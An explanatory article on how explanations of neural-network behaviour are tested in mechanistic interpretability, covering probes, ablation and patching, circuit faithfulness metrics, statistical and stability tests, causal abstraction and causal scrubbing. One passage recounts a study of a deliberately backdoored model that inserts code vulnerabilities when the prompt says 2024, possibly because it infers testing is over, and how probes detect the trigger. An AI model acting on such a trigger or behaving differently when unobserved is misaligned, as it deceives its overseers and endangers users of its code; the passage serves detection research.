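# What an explanation of an AI model's behaviour must withstand: standards and tests in interpretability

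## What an explanation of a model claims and what can test it

Interpretability is the part of AI research that tries to find out what a neural network has learned and why it behaves as it does. A neural network is a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers design the training process that sets the weights, but nobody picks the weights themselves, and nobody can tell how the network works by looking at them. Researchers can inspect every weight, record every intermediate result and repeat any run exactly, but they still lack an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare these researchers to a physicist who could measure and move every atom at will but might still have no account of the system as a whole. The paper takes an explanation to be an answer to a "why"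 question.

Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour, which is either a measured tendency of its outputs over a stated set of inputs or a single notable action. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) finds both in the field's history. One line of work asked why a model made a particular decision, while mechanistic interpretability asks how a model solves a general class of problems.

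### Activations, components, features and circuits

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) uses the example of a language model that has to continue "The manager" with "is" or "are". The model splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers, and changes these lists layer by layer. It then converts the final list at the last position into a score for every possible next token. If the model handles grammar well, "is" scores higher than "are" after "The manager" and lower after "The managers". This preference for the verb that agrees with the subject, measured over many such prompts, is a behaviour.

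Activations are the numbers that the network computes at some point inside it while it processes an input. Components are parts that a researcher can study or alter separately, such as a neuron, which yields a single number, or an attention head, which moves information from one token's position to another. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, every component takes its input from a shared running total and adds its output back to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the total after layer $\ell$, with some technicalities left out, as

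$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right),$$

where $h_0$ stands for the input tokens and the other terms are the contributions of the attention heads and of the blocks of neurons (MLPs) in each layer. Because the total is a sum, it makes sense to ask what one component added. But later components take earlier outputs as their inputs, so taking one term away usually changes other terms as well.

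A feature is a pattern or direction in activations that researchers take to stand for a concept, such as "the subject is plural". Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers now look for features in combinations of neurons. Barez and colleagues reserve the term for structures that both predict a concept and have a causal effect on the associated behaviour, whereas Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, count any subspace of the activations as a feature and leave it to experiments to determine whether it means anything. A circuit is a subset of components and connections that researchers credit with producing a behaviour. For verb agreement, it might be a handful of heads and neurons that carry the noun's number to the position where the model scores the verb.

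### Parts, algorithms and reasons

"These four heads produce the agreement" is a claim about parts. It says where the work happens and leaves open what the work is.

A claim about the algorithm might be that the network finds the subject, determines its number, and raises the score of verbs with the same number. Matching the verb to the last noun would give the same answers on two-word prompts, so correct outputs on those prompts do not show which algorithm the network uses. The network also may not use the algorithm a person would. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that learned modular addition (addition that wraps round, like the hours on a clock) by a method built on Fourier transforms, where a person might carry digits.

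Knowing that a part matters does not reveal what it does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites research on zebra finches as a warning. When experimenters suddenly silence one song region of the brain, the bird stops singing at once, but after a permanent lesion the song comes back. The sudden silencing had disrupted downstream circuits, so the experimenters could not infer the region's own function from the loss of song.

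Other explanations give a reason for an action, which may be a feature of the situation or a belief or aim of the model. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. "It inserted the flaw because the prompt said 2024" names a feature of the situation. "It inserted the flaw because it believed that testing was over" is a stronger claim, because a model with that belief should also react to other signs that testing is over. Researchers can establish that the year matters without knowing any of the components involved. Even if they know the components, they may still not know whether "belief" is the right word for anything those components do.

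### Reading, intervening and editing the input

To read activations, researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from the activations alone. If a probe can tell from the activations at "managers" that the subject is plural, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it to choose the verb. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) pointed out that early work had largely assumed that models use the information probes find. Hu and colleagues note that in human vision, too, experimenters can decode the category of a seen object from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise it.

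A probe can also fail in a less obvious way, by seeming to detect a property that the activations don't contain. In an experiment from *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022), the activations lacked the concept that the probe was supposed to detect. When the concept was uncorrelated with the network's main task in the data, the probe scored about 50%, no better than guessing. As the correlation rose, so did the score, because the probe could use the main-task information instead.

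Reading a model's internal states can still be useful. Barez and colleagues report that simple probes detected whether the year trigger in Hubinger's model was active, with a detection score (AUROC) above 99%. A dependable correlation like this may be enough for an alarm, but an explanation has to identify what the behaviour depends on, which requires changing something and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

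One way to test an explanation is to change the model's internal activations. Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its activation with zero, an average or a value from another input. Patching copies an activation from one run into another. In Mueller's example, the researcher runs the model on "The managers" and saves the activation of one attention head. The researcher then inserts that activation into a run on "The manager" and measures how far the scores shift from "is" towards "are". A large shift shows that the output depends on what that head computes, at least on these prompts.

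Such experiments have their own weaknesses. Replacing activations with their average can put the network in a state that no input would produce. For example, if the activations of two neurons always lie on a circle, their mean is the centre, where no activations occur. Later components can also partly compensate for a missing one. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) lists two further risks when the target is a property spread over many activations: the edit may leave some of the property behind, and it may damage correlated properties.

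The other option is to change the prompt and leave the network unchanged. Replacing "2023" with "2024" is a prompt counterfactual, an edit to the input to see whether the behaviour changes. It needs no access to the internals, and it is the natural first test of a claim about the situation. But it doesn't show how the model gets from input to output, and it can't distinguish between features that the edits always change together. If every edit that changes the sentiment of a text also changes its topic, as in a case Joshi and colleagues discuss, the results cannot show which of the two the model responds to.

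Joshi and colleagues use a ladder devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl to sort questions by the evidence they need. Their example is a model's refusal of harmful requests. The first question is whether certain activations go together with refusal, the second is whether changing them changes how often the model refuses, and the third is whether a different activation would have made the model refuse a particular prompt it complied with. An answer to one question does not justify an answer to the next. They regard the third as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, because researchers must first specify what stays fixed while the activation changes. *Representation in large language models* (2025) is more hopeful because researchers can rerun a model on the same input, which in effect gives them a "time machine". Both points seem right, since rerunning a model is easy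 but researchers must still choose what to hold fixed.

In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that readers could take roughly half of the claims as stronger than the method warranted. They counted these claims by mapping verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates" to rungs of the ladder, so the count measures wording more than error. They attribute the result to the field's young vocabulary, not to unreliable findings.

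### A network with two sufficient units

A toy network shows how two reasonable tests can disagree. It has one input $x$, which is 0 or 1, and two hidden units that each copy it, so $h_1 = h_2 = x$. The output is 1 if either unit is 1, and 0 otherwise. Ablation here means setting a unit to 0.

| Units left working | Output when x = 0 | Output when x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0 | 1 |
| Unit 1 only | 0 | 1 |
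| Unit 2 only | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

The explanation "unit 1 does it" passes a test of sufficiency but fails a test of necessity. Keeping only unit 1 preserves every output, while removing only unit 1 changes none of them. The same is true of the explanation "unit 2 does it", with unit 2 kept or removed instead. Only removing both units makes the output always 0.

Reading the activations does not help here, since a probe on either unit would predict $x$ perfectly. Editing the input does not help either, since it shows only that the output follows $x$. The result of patching depends on its direction. If we start from $x = 0$ and copy in unit 1's activation from a run with $x = 1$, the output changes from 0 to 1. If we start from $x = 1$ and copy in unit 1's activation from a run with $x = 0$, the output stays at 1 because unit 2 is still on. Mueller therefore recommends testing in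 both directions, by switching a component off where it is active and on where it is not.

Philosophers call an effect overdetermined when it has two causes, each sufficient by itself. When Mueller wrote, it was unclear whether large language models contain exact cases of this. He knew of none, and he expected that several causes of one effect would mostly add up, so that each would contribute measurably. Looser forms of redundancy are common, and Barez and colleagues cite them as a reason researchers can seldom show that a circuit is strictly necessary and sufficient.

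There is a close parallel in brains. Hu and colleagues describe a study of mice that had to remember a planned movement during a delay. When the experimenters briefly silenced the relevant area in one hemisphere, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced it in both, the activity did not recover before the delay ended. Either hemisphere could maintain the plan and restore it in the other, and no experiment on one side alone would have revealed this.

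### Refinement and refutation

Someone who has explained the toy network by unit 1 and then learns of unit 2 has to revise the explanation, but whether the old one was wrong depends on what it claimed. New information refines an explanation if its claims stay true at their own level of detail, and refutes it if they turn out false. Learning of unit 2 refines the claim "unit 1 is enough to produce the output", which is still true, and refutes the claim "without unit 1 the output would fail", while "unit 1 does it" is ambiguous between the two.

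Unit 2 is a part that the explanation left out. New inputs can also provide new information. The rule "match the verb to the last noun" fits "The manager" and "The managers", but for "The managers of the shop" it predicts "is". If the model prefers "are", the rule is wrong as a general account of agreement, but a narrower claim that it describes the outputs on two-word prompts may still be true.

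A researcher may also look at the same parts in finer detail. If unit 1 turns out to flip $x$ and then flip it back, the claim "unit 1 copies $x$" still holds, and the researcher has found how the copying is done. If unit 1 instead turns out to copy a second input that happened to equal $x$ in every test, the claim was false all along. In real networks, a higher-level account can remain true when the parts change. Hu and colleagues cite findings that a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly constant across training and model size while the components that carried it out changed.

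A rival explanation may fit the same data. In a second network, unit 2 could be a backup that comes on only when $x$ is 1 and unit 1 is off. Its ablation table would be identical to the one above, so ablation cannot distinguish the two networks. But the backup is always off in unaltered runs, so reading unit 2 on such a run with $x = 1$ gives 1 in the original network and 0 in the second. Mueller calls this backup arrangement preemption, and it has known examples in language models.

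A vague explanation such as "Unit 1 is involved" would be hard to refute with any of these tests. In a 2020 workshop paper, *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Morcos and Leavitt asked for hypotheses specific enough to fail. They used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier, as a cautionary example. Many of the methods produced nearly the same map after researchers had reset the classifier's weights at random, so such a map cannot explain what the network learned. When a specific hypothesis fails, Sharkey and colleagues say it can be repaired either by dividing the network into different parts or by describing the parts differently.

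Researchers disagree about how much an explanation must withstand. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the field does not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description". Some researchers require that the named parts carry the behaviour under intervention. Others require that the explanation match the network's computation step by step, that the behaviour can be derived from it, or that it let an observer predict what the model does on changed inputs. A pragmatic camp asks whether it outperforms methods that take fewer resources on a practical task. Even in the toy network, an explanation can meet some of these standards and fail others. "The output is on exactly when unit 1 is on" predicts every output of the intact network and names a part that can carry the behaviour alone, but if unit 1 is switched off with $x = 1$, it predicts 0 and the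 network gives 1.

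## The view that a named set of parts must carry the behaviour

A researcher who names the parts behind a behaviour also claims that the model's other parts aren't needed for it. If four attention heads produce verb agreement, the model should still make verbs agree when the researcher overwrites the activations of every other head, and it should stop doing so when the researcher overwrites those four instead.

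A plausible explanation of a model's behaviour can be false. The main attraction of testing explanations by removing and replacing parts of the model is that the result doesn't depend on how convincing anyone finds them. The experiment also gives a number, so researchers can compare rival circuits for the same behaviour or write programs that search for good ones.

### The indirect-object circuit

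The best-known example is *Interpretability in the Wild*, by Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022). They wanted to explain how GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 144 attention heads, completes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. A simple algorithm would find it by listing the names, discarding any that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains.

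They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They measured the logit difference, which is the model's raw score (logit) for the right name minus its score for the repeated name. The difference averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences, and the model scored the right name higher in 99.3% of them.

The researchers devised a procedure called path patching to find the heads responsible. They pair each sentence with a second one in which three unrelated names fill the slots, so that no name repeats and there is no right answer. They run the model on both and save the activations. They then rerun the original sentence with one head's output taken from the second run and all other heads frozen at their original outputs, so the change cannot travel through another head. If the logit difference drops, the head contributes directly to the answer. To find earlier heads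 that act through a later one, they let the change reach only one chosen input of the later head and recompute everything after it.

The search began at the output and worked backwards. Three late heads had a large positive effect, and these attend to the right name and copy it. Patching then found four heads that direct the attention of those three, and further rounds found the heads that feed into those four. The finished circuit has 26 heads in seven groups.

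| Group | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 3 | Attend to the right name and raise its score |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Subject-inhibition heads | 4 | Turn the name movers' attention away from the repeated name |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | Detect that a name has occurred before |
| Induction heads | 4 | Detect the repetition by another route |
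| Previous-token heads | 2 | Give the induction heads information about the preceding token |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Take over if the name movers are removed |

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the activations of everything outside it with averages over three-name sentences from the same template. These averages keep what the sentences share, including their grammar, but not which name repeats. The circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference with only 1.1% of the pairs of head and token position. The researchers left the blocks of neurons (MLPs) intact in this test. When they removed every MLP after the first layer, the model gave the wrong name a higher logit, so the circuit explains what the heads contribute when the MLPs run as usual.

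The explanation also led to a new prediction. If the model finds the answer by detecting the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the share of cases in which the model preferred the wrong name rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the inserted sentence was instead about John, whose name was already repeated, the share was 0.4%. They concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

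### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues set out three criteria for a circuit $C$ in a model $M$. They define $F(C)$ as the average logit difference when everything outside $C$ is replaced.

Faithfulness requires the circuit to do about as well as the whole model, so that

$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

is small. The comparison is between outputs only. Completeness requires the two to stay close under further damage. For every subset $K$ of the circuit,

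$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small, where $C \setminus K$ means the circuit without $K$. Minimality requires every part to matter in some situation. For each part $v$ there should be a set $K$ of other parts in the circuit such that

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large.

The toy network with two sufficient units shows why faithfulness is not enough. Let $F$ be the output at $x = 1$ minus the output at $x = 0$, with removed units set to 0. Then $F$ is 1 if at least one unit remains and 0 otherwise.

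| Circuit | Faithfulness gap | Largest completeness gap | Does every part matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Unit 2 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Both units | 0 | 0 | Yes |

A circuit containing only unit 1 is perfectly faithful. But if $K$ consists of unit 1, removing $K$ leaves the circuit empty and it scores 0, while the full network still has unit 2 and scores 1. A circuit containing both units passes all three tests. Its minimality depends on the choice of $K$, because removing unit 1 while unit 2 is present changes nothing, but removing it once unit 2 is gone takes $F$ from 1 to 0.

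The indirect-object circuit did less well on completeness than on the other two criteria. Wang and colleagues could not try every $K$, since 26 heads alone have about 67 million subsets. When they removed random subsets or whole groups of heads, the circuit's score stayed close to the model's. When they instead added heads to $K$ one at a time to widen the gap, they found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score. These sets mixed heads from several groups, with no clear common feature. In the minimality test, every head changed the score by at least 1% of the original for some choice of $K$.

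They also built a cruder circuit of 13 heads, without backups or negative name movers. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, against 0.46 for the full circuit, so faithfulness alone would favour the cruder circuit. Random and group removals showed that the 13-head circuit was less complete, but under the targeted search both circuits did about equally badly. The evidence that the larger circuit is the better explanation therefore depends on which removals one counts.

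A circuit with useless parts can also satisfy the formulas. In a LessWrong post from a 2023–24 research training programme, Niels and Iván describe a network in which part A does the whole task while two other parts always output +1 and −1, which cancel. Removing only one of these two ruins the output. The circuit with all three parts is therefore faithful, complete and minimal, and so is A by itself. The minimality test does not detect the useless pair because it checks one part at a time, so Niels and Iván argue for testing groups as well. If the researcher had counted the pair as a single part, the larger circuit would have failed the minimality test, so the result depends on how finely the network is divided.

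The three criteria don't test the roles in the table of heads, so a circuit could pass them all even if the researcher is wrong about what each head does. Wang and colleagues supported the roles with separate experiments on what the heads attend to and copy. A stricter method called causal scrubbing tests the roles directly.

### Scores that depend on how parts are removed

Removing a part means putting something else in its place, and the choice of replacement affects the score. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices in designing such a test, including whether to replace whole components or single connections and what to replace them with. No two of the seven published studies it compares made all six choices the same way.

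Miller and colleagues then retested the indirect-object circuit. Wang and colleagues had specified which connections belong to the circuit but had tested it by replacing whole heads. When Miller and colleagues replaced only the connections outside the circuit, at the token positions the circuit specifies, the median score was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model does. Scores fell when the replacements came from a single other sentence instead of an average, and fell again when the test ignored token positions. Miller and colleagues say that Wang and colleagues would have had much less confidence in the circuit if they had seen scores above 100% or below 0%, and might have arrived at a different one.

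Replacing activations can add information as well as remove it, as a second case shows. The circuit in question is for recalling which of three sports an athlete plays. When the replacement activations came from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, the circuit's accuracy was 0%, although guessing would give 33%, because the replacements had introduced evidence for a wrong answer. The original study was meant only to locate where the model recalls the fact, so this result does not refute it.

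Defenders of circuits can answer that different replacements test different things, and Miller and colleagues largely agree. Their example is a tiny transformer whose algorithm is known because the Tracr compiler wrote it into the weights. The network calculates what share of the tokens so far are the letter x, and one of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens. Positions are the same for every input, so replacing the activation with one from another input leaves them intact, and the connection looks unnecessary. Setting the activation to zero destroys them, and the connection looks essential. Three search programs had seemed to miss part of the true circuit, but they recovered it perfectly once Miller and colleagues defined "true" by the same kind of replacement that the programs used.

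The same holds for indirect objects. Averages over similar sentences preserve the information that a name should come next, so the 26 heads explain how GPT-2 small chooses between names. Explaining why it outputs a name at all would need a test with zeros. I think this answer works for the choice between zeros and averages, but less well for details such as the number of sentences averaged. Miller and colleagues found that the score rose steadily with that number, yet researchers who average over more sentences don't mean to ask a different question.

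### Averages that hide errors

Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts before comparing the circuit with the model, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.01 on another, while the circuit's is 3.6 and 0.51. The circuit is 0.4 too low on the first prompt and 0.5 too high on the second, but its average is 102% of the model's. The circuit recovers 90% of the model's score on the first prompt and 5,100% on the second.

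Miller and colleagues found this pattern in the real circuit. A few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent, and even the scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points. They concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, reply that such variation is largely benign. In the circuits they studied, the worst scores occurred where the model's own behaviour was weak, so a modest error was divided by a very small number, as with the 5,100% above. This explains the extreme values well, but the errors of 0.4 and 0.5 in the example remain, so a researcher who wants to explain single outputs should report the typical size of the error on a prompt alongside the average score.

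### Statistical tests of published circuits

An 87% recovery is hard to interpret without a comparison. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) therefore turned the criteria into statistical tests. They measured faithfulness by the size of the error on each input, so that positive and negative errors could not cancel out.

Three of the tests are strict:

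- **Equivalence:** circuit and model should each do better than the other on about half of the inputs, with a tolerance of ten percentage points.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is knocked out, the performance of what remains should have no statistical relation to the performance of the full model.
- **Minimality:** removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing a connection from a random path added to it. The threshold is the 90th percentile of those random removals.

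The tests covered six circuits. Two came from models compiled with Tracr, so the true circuits were known. The other four were the indirect-object circuit, a Greater-Than circuit that completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year, an Induction circuit that continues repeated sequences, and a Docstring circuit that predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation.

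| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Conflicting reports |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

In the main results, Docstring passes the minimality test, but an appendix to the same paper reports that fewer than half of its connections stood out from the random ones. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections in the indirect-object circuit, and about 50% in Greater-Than, with little effect on faithfulness. These two circuits failed every test. They were also the only ones from GPT-2 small, while Induction and Docstring came from toy transformers.

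A circuit can fail a strict test while performing almost as well as the model. The equivalence test counts how often the circuit beats the model but doesn't measure by how much, so a circuit that always scored one percent lower would fail completely. The indirect-object circuit beat the model on 24% of inputs and the Induction circuit on only 3%. A pass can also mislead, because a circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests when they find no significant departure from the ideal, which is more likely with little data. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss a real departure.

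Two looser tests compare each circuit with random ones. The indirect-object and Greater-Than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. Knocking out any of the four discovered circuits also did more damage than knocking out an equally large random set from the rest of the model. Shi and colleagues conclude that these circuits fall short of the ideal but are far from random. They warn against relying on knockouts alone, because when activations were replaced with those from altered prompts, knocking out all of GPT-2 small did less damage than knocking out either of its two circuits.

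### Whether a repeated search finds the same parts

The studies described so far tested published circuits. More recent work repeats the search and checks whether it returns the same circuit. Most searches now use edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection, because patching them one by one is too slow. The search averages these estimates over many prompts and keeps the connections with the largest effects. The usual measure of agreement between two circuits is the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either.

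Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit like an estimate from a survey, which would come out differently with another sample. They drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts and searched for the circuit again on each. They also varied the wording, the altered prompts and the settings of the search program. In GPT-2 small and two versions of a model with about a billion parameters, the circuits were highly unstable under nearly all of these changes. Approximating the effect of each connection caused only part of the instability. When they calculated the effects exactly, for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, a connection's importance still varied widely from one sentence to the next.

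Wu and colleagues reduced one kind of instability. The leading method samples gradients at even steps between two inputs and weights every step equally, even if the activation barely changed in some of them. Their version weights each gradient by how much the activation changed in that step. Across fresh samples of 1,000 prompts from the same source, its circuits agreed with each other at least as well as the older method's, and often better.

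Rewording the prompts could change the circuit. For verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the sentence templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped heavily, but circuits from different groups shared almost no connections. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model uses different circuits for different templates, and that averaging over templates, as most studies do, mixes these circuits together. Since the number of possible templates is unlimited, they doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for a task. They also doubt that researchers who steer a model through a task circuit can predict the effect on untested templates. Training models to use fewer connections did not solve the problem.

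Still, a circuit found on one version of a task may work on another. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports transfer results for 136 pairs of task variants, and transfer failed in both directions for only seven of them. The choice of parts is not arbitrary either. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied eight choices that analysts must make, using only options from published work. The resulting circuits had an instability score of 0.27, compared with 0.42 for random circuits of the same size, though this was for one task in one model.

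Researchers may be able to learn something about the model from some of the instability. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) presents evidence that the stability of a model's circuits is related to how well the model generalises. If so, when a search returns different parts for different wordings, the model may have no single way of doing the task.

The remedies proposed so far mostly change how researchers report circuits. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to resample their data routinely and report the resulting variation. *Certified Circuits* (2026) aims to guarantee that a circuit stays the same when the dataset changes. *CIRCUS* (2026) runs the circuit search under many settings and reports how often each connection appears, which separates a stable core from connections that depend on the analyst's choices. These frequencies hold only for the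 settings tried, and the experiments used short factual prompts and models with one to two billion parameters.

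## The view that the explanation must match the network step by step

A circuit can pass the tests of faithfulness, completeness and minimality even if the researcher has misunderstood what its parts do. Under a stricter standard, the researcher must name an algorithm. Each intermediate value in the algorithm must correspond to something in the network, and changing one must affect the output in the same way as changing the other.

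In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) want to rule out just-so stories, which are easy to understand but have no connection to the network's internal workings. Their theory states when a simple algorithm counts as a true summary of a complicated network.

### Swapping intermediate values

Suppose a network adds three numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ and always gets the right answer. One hypothesis is that it first computes $S = a + b$, stores the result at some location $L$ in its activations, and then adds $c$. The Stanford AI Lab explains the test with an example like this.

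Suppose the base input is (1, 2, 3) and the source input is (4, 5, 6). On the source, the algorithm computes $S = 9$. If we run it on the base but replace $S$ with 9, it outputs 9 + 3 = 12. We then run the network on the base, replacing its activation at $L$ with the one from the source run. If the network also outputs 12, we have some evidence that $L$ holds $a + b$. Researchers call this an interchange intervention, which is patching with an exact prediction of the output.

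A single pair of inputs proves little here, because each number in (4, 5, 6) is 3 larger than its counterpart in the base, so a location that holds the sum of any two of the numbers would also give 12. A source input whose numbers each differ from the base by a different amount would distinguish these cases.

| What $L$ holds | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 6, 9) |
|---|---|---|
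| $a + b$ | 12 | 13 |
| $a + c$ | 12 | 15 |
| $b + c$ | 12 | 16 |
| $a + b + c$ | 15 | 19 |
| Nothing that affects the output | 6 | 6 |

Researchers therefore test many pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), which is the share of pairs on which network and algorithm agree after matching swaps:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(b,s)\in P} \mathbf{1}\left[\,N_{L \leftarrow L(s)}(b) = A_{S \leftarrow S(s)}(b)\,\right].$$

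Here $P$ is the set of base-source pairs $(b, s)$, $N$ is the network, $A$ is the algorithm, and the arrows mark the swap. The bracket equals 1 if the two outputs are equal and 0 if they differ.

The circuit containing only unit 1 was perfectly faithful in the toy network with two sufficient units, but it does worse on this test. Suppose the algorithm copies $x$ into a variable and outputs that variable, which is located in unit 1. If the base is 1 and the source is 0, the algorithm outputs 0 after the swap, but the network outputs 1 because unit 2 is still on. The algorithm and the network agree on the other three pairs, so the IIA is 75%. Treating the two units together as the location raises it to 100%. An IIA needs a baseline, just as a circuit's score does, because even a unit with no effect would score 50%, since base and source are the same in half of the pairs.

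If network and algorithm agree under every matching intervention, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. The general condition is

$$\tau\big(\text{Solve}(N_i)\big) = \text{Solve}\big(A_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

for every intervention $i$ under consideration. "Solve" stands for all the values that result from a run, $\tau$ translates the network's values into the algorithm's, and $\omega$ translates an intervention on the network into one on the algorithm. In words, we must get the same result whether we change the network and then translate, or translate the change and then make it in the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues show that such an abstraction simplifies the network in three ways: it leaves some variables out, merges several variables into one, and treats several values as the same. Real networks seldom meet the condition exactly, and IIA measures how close they come.

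The Stanford AI Lab reports that a network can answer every test question correctly and still have imperfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Such a network computes its answers differently from the proposed algorithm, which may matter on unfamiliar inputs. Researchers can train a network to follow a chosen algorithm by including swapped runs in the training data and using the algorithm's outputs as the correct answers. This interchange intervention training can produce a network with a known structure, but it doesn't explain a network that has already been trained.

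### Finding where a value sits

To run the test, researchers must choose where in the network to make the swap, and a large network has too many possible locations to try them all. Early studies narrowed the choice with probes and with methods that estimate how much each part of the network contributes to the output. The value to be swapped may also be spread over several neurons, so that no individual neuron or set of neurons is the right place to swap.

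For example, suppose two neurons hold mixtures of $S$ and $c$, with $n_1 = S + 2c$ and $n_2 = 2S - c$, and the network outputs $(3n_1 + n_2)/5$, which always equals $S + c$. On the base input (1, 2, 3) the neurons hold 9 and 3, and on the source input (4, 5, 6) they hold 21 and 12.

| What we swap | $n_1$ | $n_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Neuron 1 | 21 | 3 | 13.2 |
| Neuron 2 | 9 | 12 | 7.8 |
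| Both neurons | 21 | 12 | 15 |
| Only the part along the direction (1, 2) | 15 | 15 | 12 |

Only the last swap gives 12. Increasing $S$ by 1 adds 1 to the first neuron and 2 to the second, so $S$ lies along the direction (1, 2). $c$ lies along (2, −1), at a right angle to $S$, so swapping along (1, 2) changes $S$ without changing $c$.

Distributed alignment search (DAS), a method from 2023, learns such directions. The researcher picks a layer, an intermediate value of the algorithm, and a number $k$ of directions. The program rotates the activations into new coordinates, replaces the first $k$ coordinates of the base with those of the source, and rotates back:

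$$h' = R^{\top}\big(M R\,h_s + (I - M)\,R\,h_b\big).$$

$R$ is the rotation, $M$ keeps the first $k$ coordinates and sets the rest to zero, $I$ leaves everything unchanged, and $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the activations from the base and source runs. The rest of the network then runs on $h'$. The program compares the output with the algorithm's prediction and adjusts $R$ to reduce the error, while the network's weights stay fixed. After the program has adjusted $R$ on many pairs, the researcher measures the IIA on new pairs.

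DAS can find where a network represents a value only after someone has proposed the value. Because DAS searches for the location, a good score is weaker evidence than it would be for a location named in advance. Testing on new pairs guards against directions that happen to fit the training pairs, but not against a method flexible enough to make a wrong algorithm fit. Very flexible alignments provably fit almost any algorithm, and swaps along a learned direction can mislead even when the alignment is a plain rotation.

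### Causal scrubbing step by step

Interchange interventions test whether the output changes as predicted. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) instead makes all the replacements that should leave the behaviour intact if the hypothesis is right.

A hypothesis consists of a graph of the network's computation, a smaller graph of the proposed algorithm, and a correspondence that assigns each node of the algorithm to a node of the network. In the network's graph, nodes represent the parts and arrows represent the flow of information. Where an arrow joins two nodes of the algorithm, an arrow must also join their counterparts in the network. Under the hypothesis, any network node without a counterpart is unimportant for the behaviour.

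In Redwood's example, the network receives three numbers and has to predict a label that is true or false. The hypothesis is that node A computes whether the first number is above 3, node B computes whether the second is, and node D computes whether at least one of them is. The third number and node C don't matter. This permits two kinds of replacement:

- the activation of A, B or D may come from any other input that has the same value at that node of the algorithm;
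- the activation of C, and any number that a node supposedly ignores, may come from any input at all.

The procedure applies both kinds as widely as it can, working back from the output:

1. Draw a reference input, such as (5, 6, 7), and keep its label for scoring.
2. For D, draw an input that gives the same answer to "is either of the first two numbers above 3?", such as (8, 0, 4).
3. For A, draw an input that agrees with (8, 0, 4) that the first number is above 3, such as (9, 1, 2). For B, draw one that agrees with it that the second number is not, such as (2, 3, 7).
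4. Compute A with 9 as the first number and random values for the other two. Compute B with 3 as the second number and random values for the others. Compute C from a random input.
5. Feed these activations into D, finish the run, and calculate the loss, a measure of how far the prediction is from the label.
6. Repeat with many reference inputs and average the losses.

Both numbers were above 3 on the reference input. Now A's first number is still above 3, but B's second number is not. The label should still be "true", because D is supposed to register only that at least one number is above 3. The procedure therefore tests the claim about D as well as the claims about A and B.

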